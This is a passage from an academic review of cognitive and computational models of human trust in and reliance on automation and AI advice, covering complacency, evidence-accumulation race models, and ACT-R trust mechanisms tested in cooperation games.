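| Almost never accepted "safe" without checking | 9 | 6 |

A fixed tendency to repeat would not explain this shift, because it would produce as many consistent people at the start as at the end. A tendency that grows with experience could explain it, as could students gradually making up their minds about the aid. The students also had a practical reason to stop checking, since average tracking scores rose from 156 to 202 points per block of 25 trials while scores for finding threats stayed at about 100.

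The categories exaggerate how settled people were. Each block had only seven or eight alarms on average, so "more than 90 per cent" meant all of them. A student who followed 85 per cent of alarms in the long run would, by chance, follow every alarm in about 30 per cent of blocks. Schuler and Yang also kept the aid's reliability constant and reported no trust ratings, so their results cannot show whether students would have changed their behaviour if the aid had improved or failed. Because every trial began on the tracking display, a student who ignored the aid and never looked at the photographs would count as relying on it whenever it signalled "safe".

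## What part does attention play?

Two kinds of attention affect reliance. When an operator is deciding whether to take over, their thoughts can shift between a ruined batch and a mistake made by hand. Once they have left the automation running, they can watch it or do something else. Only this second kind of attention determines whether they notice a fault.

Decision field theory deals with the first form of attention, and shifts in that attention produce the noise in preference. The noise is proportional to the payoffs, so halving every payoff would halve the swings in preference. In extended decision field theory (EDFT), these shifts are only one part of a random term of fixed size, so preference fluctuates as widely when the stakes are low as when they are high.

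EDFT does not model how operators monitor the automation. In the model, the operator learns about a visible mode at every update, however much they trust it. A modeller could use a higher b₁ for someone who looks less often. An operator with b₁ = 2 who looks at a random one in five updates would, on average, learn as slowly as an operator with b₁ = 10 who always looks. But b₁ stays the same for a whole session, whereas a real operator may look less often as the controller keeps working.

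In Morita and colleagues' ACT-R model, the simulated operator has to find the vehicle in every cycle, which takes time, but it looks just as often when the automation's utility is near 10 as when it is near 0. Zuniga and colleagues' model of the mine comes closer to describing a choice about where to look, because checking the hidden cart is one of the actions whose utility the simulated operator learns.

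### Complacency

People often monitor a task less well when it is automated than when they do it by hand, an effect researchers call complacency. Aviation researchers worried about it early on. In *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues list it among the possible costs of automated cockpits, along with poorer awareness of the system and more difficulty returning to manual control. According to a 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Morita and colleagues' participants had only one task, so a model of their behaviour may not have needed to include complacency.

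It can be sensible for an operator to check automation less often. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes engineering models of monitoring, which assume that people look at information according to its expected value and the time and effort needed to get it. Suppose an operator loses 1 point for each check and gains 50 for finding a fault. If one check in ten would find a fault, a check gains 5 points on average. If only one in 200 would, it gains a quarter of a point, which is less than the point lost, and the operator does better by attending to something else. A missed fault therefore doesn't prove that the operator was careless.

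The same reasoning applies to advice from AI. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people receive advice and then choose how much more information to gather. The advice can make their decisions worse even though they choose sensibly. For example, suppose a correct decision between two options earns 60 points, and inspecting the evidence deducts 5 points but makes a person right 95 per cent of the time. Without advice, a person averages 52 points by inspecting and 30 by guessing. Now add an AI system that is right 90 per cent of the time, and suppose that combining its advice with inspection would raise accuracy to 97 per cent. Accepting the advice unchecked earns 54 points on average, while inspecting as well earns 53.2. The person therefore stops inspecting and ends up slightly better off than before, but accuracy falls from 95 to 90 per cent, which is worse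 for anyone else the errors harm.

Checking less also affects what the operator learns. Someone who avoids the automation can keep underrating it, as in the hot stove effect, and someone who uses it without watching can keep overrating it. If a controller succeeds half the time but its operator notices only one failure in four and counts the rest as successes, simple trust updating will bring trust to about 0.88 instead of 0.5.

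Farrell and Lewandowsky built a computational model of complacency in *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000). A connectionist model is a network of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience. Their model reproduces the basic complacency effect and how it changes with the variability of the automation's reliability, the complexity of the task, and whether the operator gets control back from time to time. Experiments had already shown that returning control intermittently could prevent complacency, so the model explains this result after the fact. In networks of this kind, responses can weaken without practice and recover with later practice, which suggests one reason a period of manual control might help.

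EDFT gives a different reason for returning control to the operator. Operators who underrate their own manual control may stay with bad automation, and a required period of manual control would correct that mistake. They would then notice faults no sooner than before, but would be more willing to act on them. If complacency is the problem, the manual period should instead help them notice faults sooner. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by asking operators to report faults as well as respond to them.

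### A race between two responses

Complacency can build up over a whole session. Evidence-accumulation models, such as decision field theory, can also describe the few seconds in which a person weighs automated advice against other evidence. In decision field theory, evidence for one option counts against the other. In a race model, each response has its own running total of evidence, called an accumulator, and the first to reach its threshold determines the choice.

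Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, used a race model called the linear ballistic accumulator. Each accumulator begins at a random starting point and rises at a steady rate, which varies randomly from trial to trial. The response time is

response time = t₀ + (threshold − starting point) / rate

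where t₀ is the time needed to take in the display and press a key.

Advice can affect the race by excitation, which speeds up the accumulator for the recommended response, or by inhibition, which slows down the other one. Suppose two aircraft are going to come too close to each other. Both accumulators start at 0 and have a threshold of 2. Without advice, "conflict" rises by 1 unit a second and "no conflict" by 0.5. Let excitation add 0.25 to a rate and inhibition subtract 0.25. Leaving out t₀ and the random variation, the finishing times are:

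| Advice | "Conflict" (correct) | "No conflict" (wrong) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.0 s | 4.0 s |
| Correct, by excitation | 1.6 s | 4.0 s |
| Correct, by inhibition | 2.0 s | 8.0 s |
| Incorrect, by excitation | 2.0 s | 2.7 s |
| Incorrect, by inhibition | 2.7 s | 4.0 s |

Because the rates vary, the slower accumulator sometimes finishes first, and this happens more often when the finishing times are close. Correct advice therefore improves accuracy and incorrect advice reduces it, whether the advice acts through excitation or inhibition. However, correct advice makes the correct response faster only through excitation, and incorrect advice makes it slower only through inhibition.

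Strong excitation also creates a risk that the recommended response will reach its threshold even if the person never looks at the aircraft. Inhibition can't push any response to its threshold, so the person still has to get evidence from the display.

### Detecting aircraft conflicts

Strickland and colleagues tested these possibilities with 24 people, mostly students, who each made 2,400 decisions over two days. On each trial, two aircraft flew towards an intersection at the same altitude, and the participant had up to eight seconds to decide whether they would pass within five nautical miles of each other. On half the trials, a decision aid displayed "CONFLICT" or "NON-CONF" beside each aircraft. It was wrong once in every ten trials.

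| Trials | Accuracy | Mean time for correct responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct advice | 94% | 2.08 s |
| Similar trials without advice | 89% | 2.03 s |
| Incorrect advice | 73% | 2.48 s |
| Similar trials without advice | 89% | 2.02 s |

Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster, and incorrect advice made them less accurate and slower, which is the pattern to expect from inhibition, given the table of finishing times. Consistent with this, the fitted model contained some excitation but much more inhibition, which accounted for most of the benefit of correct advice and most of the harm of incorrect advice. Thresholds hardly changed. Strickland and colleagues also tested a version in which reading the advice gave one response a head start, and found no support for it.

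People who gained the most accuracy from correct advice also lost the most from incorrect advice (r = 0.79). In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) describes this sort of trade-off as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls".

Strickland and colleagues suggest that participants used inhibition because it raised accuracy while leaving the decisions to them. The scoring discouraged blind acceptance. The penalty for wrongly accepting advice was nine times the penalty for wrongly rejecting it, so someone who followed the aid on all 600 trials of a session would have gained 540 points and lost 540. Participants didn't know the exact penalties, but they knew that the one for accepting bad advice was larger. At their average accuracy, they would even have earned slightly more points by ignoring the aid, although it raised their overall accuracy from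 89 to about 92 per cent.

Inhibition may not be a strategy, because conflicting information may slow people down more than matching information speeds them up, whatever the penalties are. Strickland and colleagues mention a similarity to the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. People slow down a lot when the word names a different colour, but speed up only a little when it names the same one. Repeating the experiment with equal penalties would help settle the question.

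### When the aid takes over

A later study from the same group, *Automated decision aids* (2023), used the aircraft task with aids that were 75 or 95 per cent reliable. The more reliable aid had larger effects on choices and response times, and participants trusted it more. They treated the less reliable aid mainly as an adviser, but the more reliable aid's advice also added directly to the evidence for the response it recommended. This excitation was stronger in people who reported more trust.

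A rule that only raises trust after successes would also predict that people follow the better aid more often. In the accumulation model, people also use that aid's advice differently, which could let them answer after studying the aircraft very little, much like complacency within a single decision.

A second task can have the opposite effect. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, reanalysed an experiment in which some blocks of trials also required a special response to aircraft with certain call signs. In those blocks, excitation from the advice was lower and thresholds for the conflict decision were higher. The difference in excitation was fairly clear, although neither kind of block alone gave good evidence of any excitation.

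This seems to contradict the finding that complacency occurs when people have several tasks, but the effect may depend on where the other task draws attention rather than on how many tasks there are. The call sign was beside the aircraft, so the second duty gave participants another reason to look there and to avoid answering too soon. In the research on complacency, the other tasks competed with the automated one for attention, which gave people a reason to look elsewhere.

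### Advice from AI

*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of race model to how people accept or reject advice about X-rays. In the first experiment, 46 people saw images with the verdict "fractured" or "not fractured", which supposedly came from an AI system in one block and from other participants in another. They agreed equally often with both sources, but took about 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI. In the model, this delay came from a higher threshold for AI advice. Letting evidence also accumulate at a different rate for AI advice did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. The results were similar in a second experiment, in which the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists.

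If researchers had studied only choices, they would have concluded that people treated the two sources alike. The size of the delay is less certain, because a coding error in the first experiment made the AI's advice correct on 64 per cent of trials and the human advice correct on 67 per cent. The AI's advice was wrong on only about six more of the 196 trials, but participants may have noticed some of these errors.

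People may also favour AI only in some situations. *A race to belief* (2025) applied a model with one total of evidence and two thresholds to choices between AI and human informants in 30 situations. The total moved towards the AI's threshold in situations that called for knowledge and towards the human's in social ones. In both, the total started near the midpoint between the thresholds, so a general bias towards one source did not explain the choices.

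*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) argues that fluent AI output moves people's starting point so close to acceptance that they accept an answer after very little thought. It proposes measuring this bias with an accumulation model. The experiments so far don't settle whether the bias exists. Van Maanen and colleagues found no difference in starting preference between AI and human advice, but people could have been biased towards accepting both. The advice was also a verdict of only one or two words, which is hardly fluent text.

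### What response times and gaze can add

A choice alone can't show whether someone checked the evidence and agreed with the aid or accepted its advice unchecked, but response times give some indication. In their aircraft data, Strickland and colleagues found that bad advice slowed correct responses but good advice did not speed them up. They suggest that researchers with too few trials for modelling look for the same pattern. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports a similar result from a different method. People classified shapes with an automated cue, and a measure based on response times showed that valid cues generally left decision efficiency unchanged, although they helped with difficult tasks.

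Takeover times are harder to interpret when operators also choose when to look at the automation. An operator who takes control 12 seconds after a fault begins may have spent ten of those seconds looking elsewhere, or may have watched the fault for all 12 before deciding it was serious. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of accumulation models in traffic, describes models with a single threshold that predict when a driver will brake. A similar model could predict takeovers, with evidence of a fault accumulating only while the operator is looking at the automation. Eye tracking would show when the operator was looking.

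Even when people can respond at any moment, the timing of their responses may reveal less about their trust than it seems to. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, 65 people could adjust a trust slider whenever they liked while a simulated robot arm moved objects. The timing of their adjustments depended mostly on the robot's progress on its task, and hardly at all on how much they trusted it.

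Some experiments record looking without an eye tracker. In Zuniga and colleagues' mine task and Schuler and Yang's tracking task, the information needed to check the automation was on a hidden display, so every look required a deliberate action. These actions are easy to count, but they take more effort than a glance, so people may check less often than they otherwise would. Eye tracking doesn't require the extra action, but people can look at a display without taking in what is on it.

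Tracking people's gaze would be a particularly direct test of the two ways of using advice in the aircraft task. If a highly reliable aid can trigger a response by itself, people should sometimes answer before looking at the aircraft's positions and speeds. If they use its advice only to inhibit the response it didn't recommend, they should always look at the aircraft first, even when they agree with the aid.

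## Do the models need a separate variable for trust?

Gao and Lee make trust a state that develops from belief and helps determine preference. Blaha and colleagues leave trust out of their model and derive reliance from remembered searches. Juvina and colleagues add a trust mechanism to ACT-R, where it changes what the simulated person finds rewarding. A separate trust variable is worth having only if it helps a model predict something that beliefs, memories or learned utilities can't predict without it.

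Gao and Lee's version lets researchers compare the simulated operator with people's ratings of trust as well as their choices. The difference between rated trust and rated self-confidence also helped to predict what Lee and Moray's operators did. But deleting trust and self-confidence from the model would leave the simulated choices unchanged, because the equation for preference uses only the two beliefs, the previous preference and noise. Trust would matter to those choices only if it changed at a different speed from self-confidence, or if something besides belief and noise affected it.

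Blaha and colleagues regard trust as an attitude separate from the mechanisms of decision making, and reliance as the behaviour that indicates it. Their model reproduced most of the averages in the aided-search experiment with standard memory settings, so a trust variable had little left to explain. They suggest that experience with automation may affect trust so strongly that modelling this feedback is enough. They also warn that individual, organisational and cultural influences, which they tried to keep out of the experiment, may matter more elsewhere. Their position has a further difficulty, because if remembered outcomes fully determine reliance, the operator's attitude has no effect on it, and reliance can indicate trust only because both depend on the same memories.

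### A trust mechanism built for games

Juvina's mechanism comes from research on games in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Collins, Juvina and Gluck (2016), in *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior*, used these payoffs:

| Choices | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 1 each | 1 each |
| One defects | 4 for the defector, −4 for the other | 4 for the defector, −1 for the other |
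| Both defect | −1 each | −4 each |

Over many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players do best if both always cooperate. In Chicken, they do best by taking turns defecting, which earns each an average of 1.5 points a round.

In *Generalization of Learning in Games of Strategic Interaction* (Juvina, Lebiere and colleagues, 2012), 60 pairs of people played 200 rounds each of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, with more extreme payoffs. Some pairs started with the Prisoner's Dilemma and others with Chicken. Pairs took turns more often in Chicken if they had already played the Prisoner's Dilemma. They could not have been copying their earlier moves, because the best pattern in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to repeat the same move. Pairs also cooperated more in the Prisoner's Dilemma if they had already played Chicken, but this could partly be habit, since many had cooperated in Chicken too.

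Juvina and colleagues proposed that players who had come to trust each other in the first game were more willing to take risks together in the second. Players who rated each other higher after the first game tended to cooperate more in the second (correlations of 0.28 for Chicken and 0.47 for the Prisoner's Dilemma). However, the ratings also reflected how much the pair had already cooperated, and they combined questions about trust with questions about fairness and satisfaction. Pairs that had cooperated well might have kept cooperating regardless of how they felt about each other.

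In the ACT-R model, the simulated player recalls what the partner did after similar rounds and uses this to predict the partner's next move. Given that prediction, the player chooses the move with the higher learned utility. Trust affects the choice indirectly, by determining how much reward each result brings.

The model keeps two running totals, both starting at zero. The first, called trust, rises whenever the partner cooperates and falls whenever the partner defects. The second, called trust-invest, represents the need to establish trust. It rises when both players defect, and falls when the simulated player cooperates but the partner defects. The two totals determine which reward applies:

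trust above zero: reward = own payoff + partner's payoff − partner's previous payoff

only trust-invest above zero: reward = partner's payoff

neither above zero: reward = own payoff − partner's payoff

The table gives the rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma, assuming that both players cooperated in the previous round.

| Result of the round | Trust above zero | Only trust-invest above zero | Neither above zero |
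| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the partner cooperates | −1 | −4 | 8 |
| Only the simulated player cooperates | −1 | 4 | −8 |
| Both defect | −3 | −1 | 0 |

A simulated player with trust above zero gets more reward from mutual cooperation than from exploiting the partner. When neither total is above zero, exploitation brings the largest reward.

Trust-invest can get a pair of players out of repeated defection. After both players defect for several rounds, trust is negative but trust-invest is positive. A player who then cooperates alone loses 4 points but receives a reward of 4, which makes the player more likely to cooperate again. Trust rises if the partner starts to cooperate. Otherwise, each attempt lowers trust-invest, and once it reaches zero, another attempt brings a reward of −8.

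The totals carry over to the second game, which is how the model explains transfer. A simulated player who starts Chicken with trust above zero gets an average reward of 1.5 a round for taking turns, compared with 1 for steady mutual cooperation and −1 for letting the partner win every time.

In EDFT, trust reflects how well the operator believes the automation can perform. In Juvina's model, memory supplies the expectation about the partner, and trust changes what the player values. Trust therefore has a separate role in Juvina's model, but that role is hard to transfer to the pasteurizer because the controllers receive no payoff.

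### Testing the mechanism on new players

Collins and colleagues published the model's predictions in April 2015 and then compared them with the behaviour of 320 people recruited online. Each person played 50 rounds of one game, then 50 rounds of either a second game or the same one, with a program they believed was another person. One version of the program copied the participant's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. Another did the same but kept defecting after a successful defection. Each version also cooperated at random times if it was meant to be trustworthy, or defected at random times if not. The two strategies, two levels of trustworthiness and four game orders made 16 conditions.

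Across the conditions, the correlation between the predicted and observed rates of each outcome was 0.66, compared with 0.87 for the data to which the researchers originally fitted the model. The predictions were most accurate for untrustworthy partners who kept defecting (a correlation of 0.96), but people's behaviour varied little with such partners. Predictions were often poor when participants played Chicken first, with correlations as low as −0.03. Collins and colleagues suggest that these participants attended more to payoffs than the original participants did because their pay depended on their scores.

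The researchers also ran versions of the model without one or both totals. A version with neither total used the same reward throughout.

| Version | Correlation with people's behaviour | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust and trust-invest | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Trust only | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Neither, rewarding own payoff | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Neither, rewarding own payoff minus partner's | 0.46 | 0.30 |

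Three other fixed rewards gave correlations of 0.32 or less. So a reward that changes during play predicts people's behaviour better than any of these fixed rewards, but the comparison does not show that trust causes the change. The trust total is a tally of the partner's moves, which are already in the simulated player's memory. A simulated player that switched rewards based on how often it remembered the partner cooperating might behave in much the same way.

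Gonzalez, Ben-Asher and colleagues (2015) offer another possible rival in *A cognitive model of dynamic cooperation with varied interdependency information*. They used an IBL model of the Prisoner's Dilemma to test six ways players might take account of an opponent's outcomes, one of which was to ignore them. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try every simpler model.

The evidence on transfer is weaker still. The model predicted that the kind of transfer seen between pairs of people would not occur with these scripted partners, and it mostly did not, so the experiment could not test how well trust explains such transfer. With an untrustworthy tit-for-tat partner, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was higher when Chicken came first (30 per cent of rounds instead of 16), whereas the model had predicted a fall from 11 to 3. Collins and colleagues think that people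 carried over a pattern they had used in Chicken, an explanation that does not require trust.

### Trust in someone who isn't there

Juvina, Collins and colleagues (2019) extended the theory to machines in *Toward a Unified Theory of Learned Trust in Interpersonal and Human-Machine Interactions*. They use it to explain several findings, including that early breaches of trust do more harm than late ones, although simple trust updating and IBL can also produce this pattern. A more distinctive prediction is that trust decays when there is no evidence about whether a person or machine is trustworthy.

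Suppose an operator has seen a controller succeed every time and then spends a month away from it. In an IBL model with no starting memories of failure, expected reliability would stay at 100 per cent. In EDFT, the operator's belief would also stay at 100 per cent if the operator had expected perfection from the start. Juvina and colleagues' theory, however, predicts that trust would fall.

Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, looked for such a decline in a game with 44 participants. They later excluded 11, mainly for erratic responses. In each round, participants divided 40 points between themselves and three partners, all of them computer programs. An available partner received four times the points sent and returned three-quarters of the total, so each point sent brought back three. One partner was always available, another was available every three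 rounds on average, and the third every six. Points sent to an unavailable partner came back unchanged.

For the first 70 rounds, participants sent increasingly more points to the partner who was always available and fewer to the other two, although all three were equally generous. Collins and Juvina attribute this to trust declining between interactions. But someone who trusted all three equally would also have favoured the available partner, because each point sent to that partner returned 3 points, compared with averages of about 1.7 and 1.3 from the others.

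The final trust ratings are better evidence. They were 3.58 out of 5 for the always-available partner and 2.90 and 2.76 for the others. However, the instructions said that an absent partner had chosen not to interact, so participants may have treated each absence as a sign of unreliability. If so, trust fell because of that evidence rather than a lack of evidence.

After round 70, the partners returned only as much as participants had sent. Participants quickly sent less to the always-available partner and briefly sent slightly more to the others. Collins and Juvina interpret this as an attempt to build trust elsewhere. Memory could also explain it, because participants might not yet have seen the less available partners become less generous, and would still remember them returning triple.

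For the first 70 rounds, the ACT-R model fitted about equally well with and without its trust mechanism (correlations of 0.96 and 0.97). For the last 50, the correlation was 0.83 with both totals, 0.61 with trust alone and 0.41 with neither. The mechanism helped when the partners changed, but it also added settings that the researchers could adjust to fit the data.

Half the participants thought their partners were people and half thought they were computer programs, but the two groups divided their points in almost the same way. This gives some support for using the same mechanism for both kinds of partner, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

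### What counts as trust in a model?

Blaha and colleagues' model matched ratings of perceived reliability, but trust, as Lee and See define it, also involves uncertainty and vulnerability. An operator may think that a controller works 95 per cent of the time and still not trust it with an expensive batch. The match therefore does not show that the model captures trust as an attitude.

Collins and colleagues' questionnaire came closer to this definition because it covered both people's expectations and their willingness to let the partner influence the outcome. In an experiment on automation, researchers could ask participants about reliability and trust separately, then check which set of answers the model's estimate predicts better.

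Morita and colleagues interpret the utility of the rule for leaving automation on as trust, but utility depends on the size of the rewards as well as on performance. If the automation always keeps the vehicle on the line, doubling the reward from 10 to 20 would eventually double the rule's utility. There is little reason to expect people's trust in the automation to double, because it would be no more capable than before. Researchers could test this interpretation by changing the reward and asking participants to rate their trust.

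Juvina's trust totals also need to be checked against people's ratings. Collins and Juvina fed participants' decisions and payoffs into their model to infer each person's trust, and the average inferred trust closely followed the trust total from the model's own runs (r = 0.99). Since the same equations produced both values, the correlation is little evidence that either matched the trust people felt.

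### Experiments that could decide the matter

One test is whether trust ratings predict reliance after accounting for what people remember. In Collins and colleagues' experiment, trust in the partner after the first game explained 10 per cent of the variance in cooperation during the second. People's general tendency to trust others did not predict their cooperation. But the analysis did not control for results in the first game, and a partner who often cooperated could have raised both trust and later cooperation. Researchers studying automation could estimate each operator's expected outcomes from their past episodes, then test whether adding the operator's trust rating improves predictions of what they do next.

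Another test is whether trust carries over to a new task. Collins, Juvina and Gluck (2016) predicted in *Game-Specific and Player-Specific Knowledge Combine to Drive Transfer of Learning* that learning would transfer between games even with a new partner, but more strongly with the same one. The paper describes a planned experiment and gives no human results. A version for automation could move operators from the pasteurizer to an unrelated task, with a controller from either the same manufacturer or a new one. Greater initial reliance on the familiar manufacturer's controller could come from trust, but an IBL model that stored the manufacturer's name with each episode would also produce it. The models would have to predict how quickly this advantage fades as operators gain experience with the new task.

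Trust ratings and use can also diverge. In Kahr and colleagues' study, late errors lowered trust but not reliance. This alone does not prove that a model needs a trust variable, because Lebiere and colleagues' model has none, and in its published figures reliability estimates and use also diverged after early failures. The simulated operator uses the cues for the present search when deciding whether to rely on the automation, but not when estimating the automation's overall reliability.

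A stronger test would change trust without changing what operators have seen the automation do. After a long period of good performance, researchers could tell half the operators that the manufacturer had hidden faults in an unrelated product. If these operators used the controller less but still gave the same estimate of its reliability, remembered outcomes alone would not explain the change. If they reported less trust but used the controller as much as before, a model would need a trust variable to predict their ratings but not to predict their reliance.
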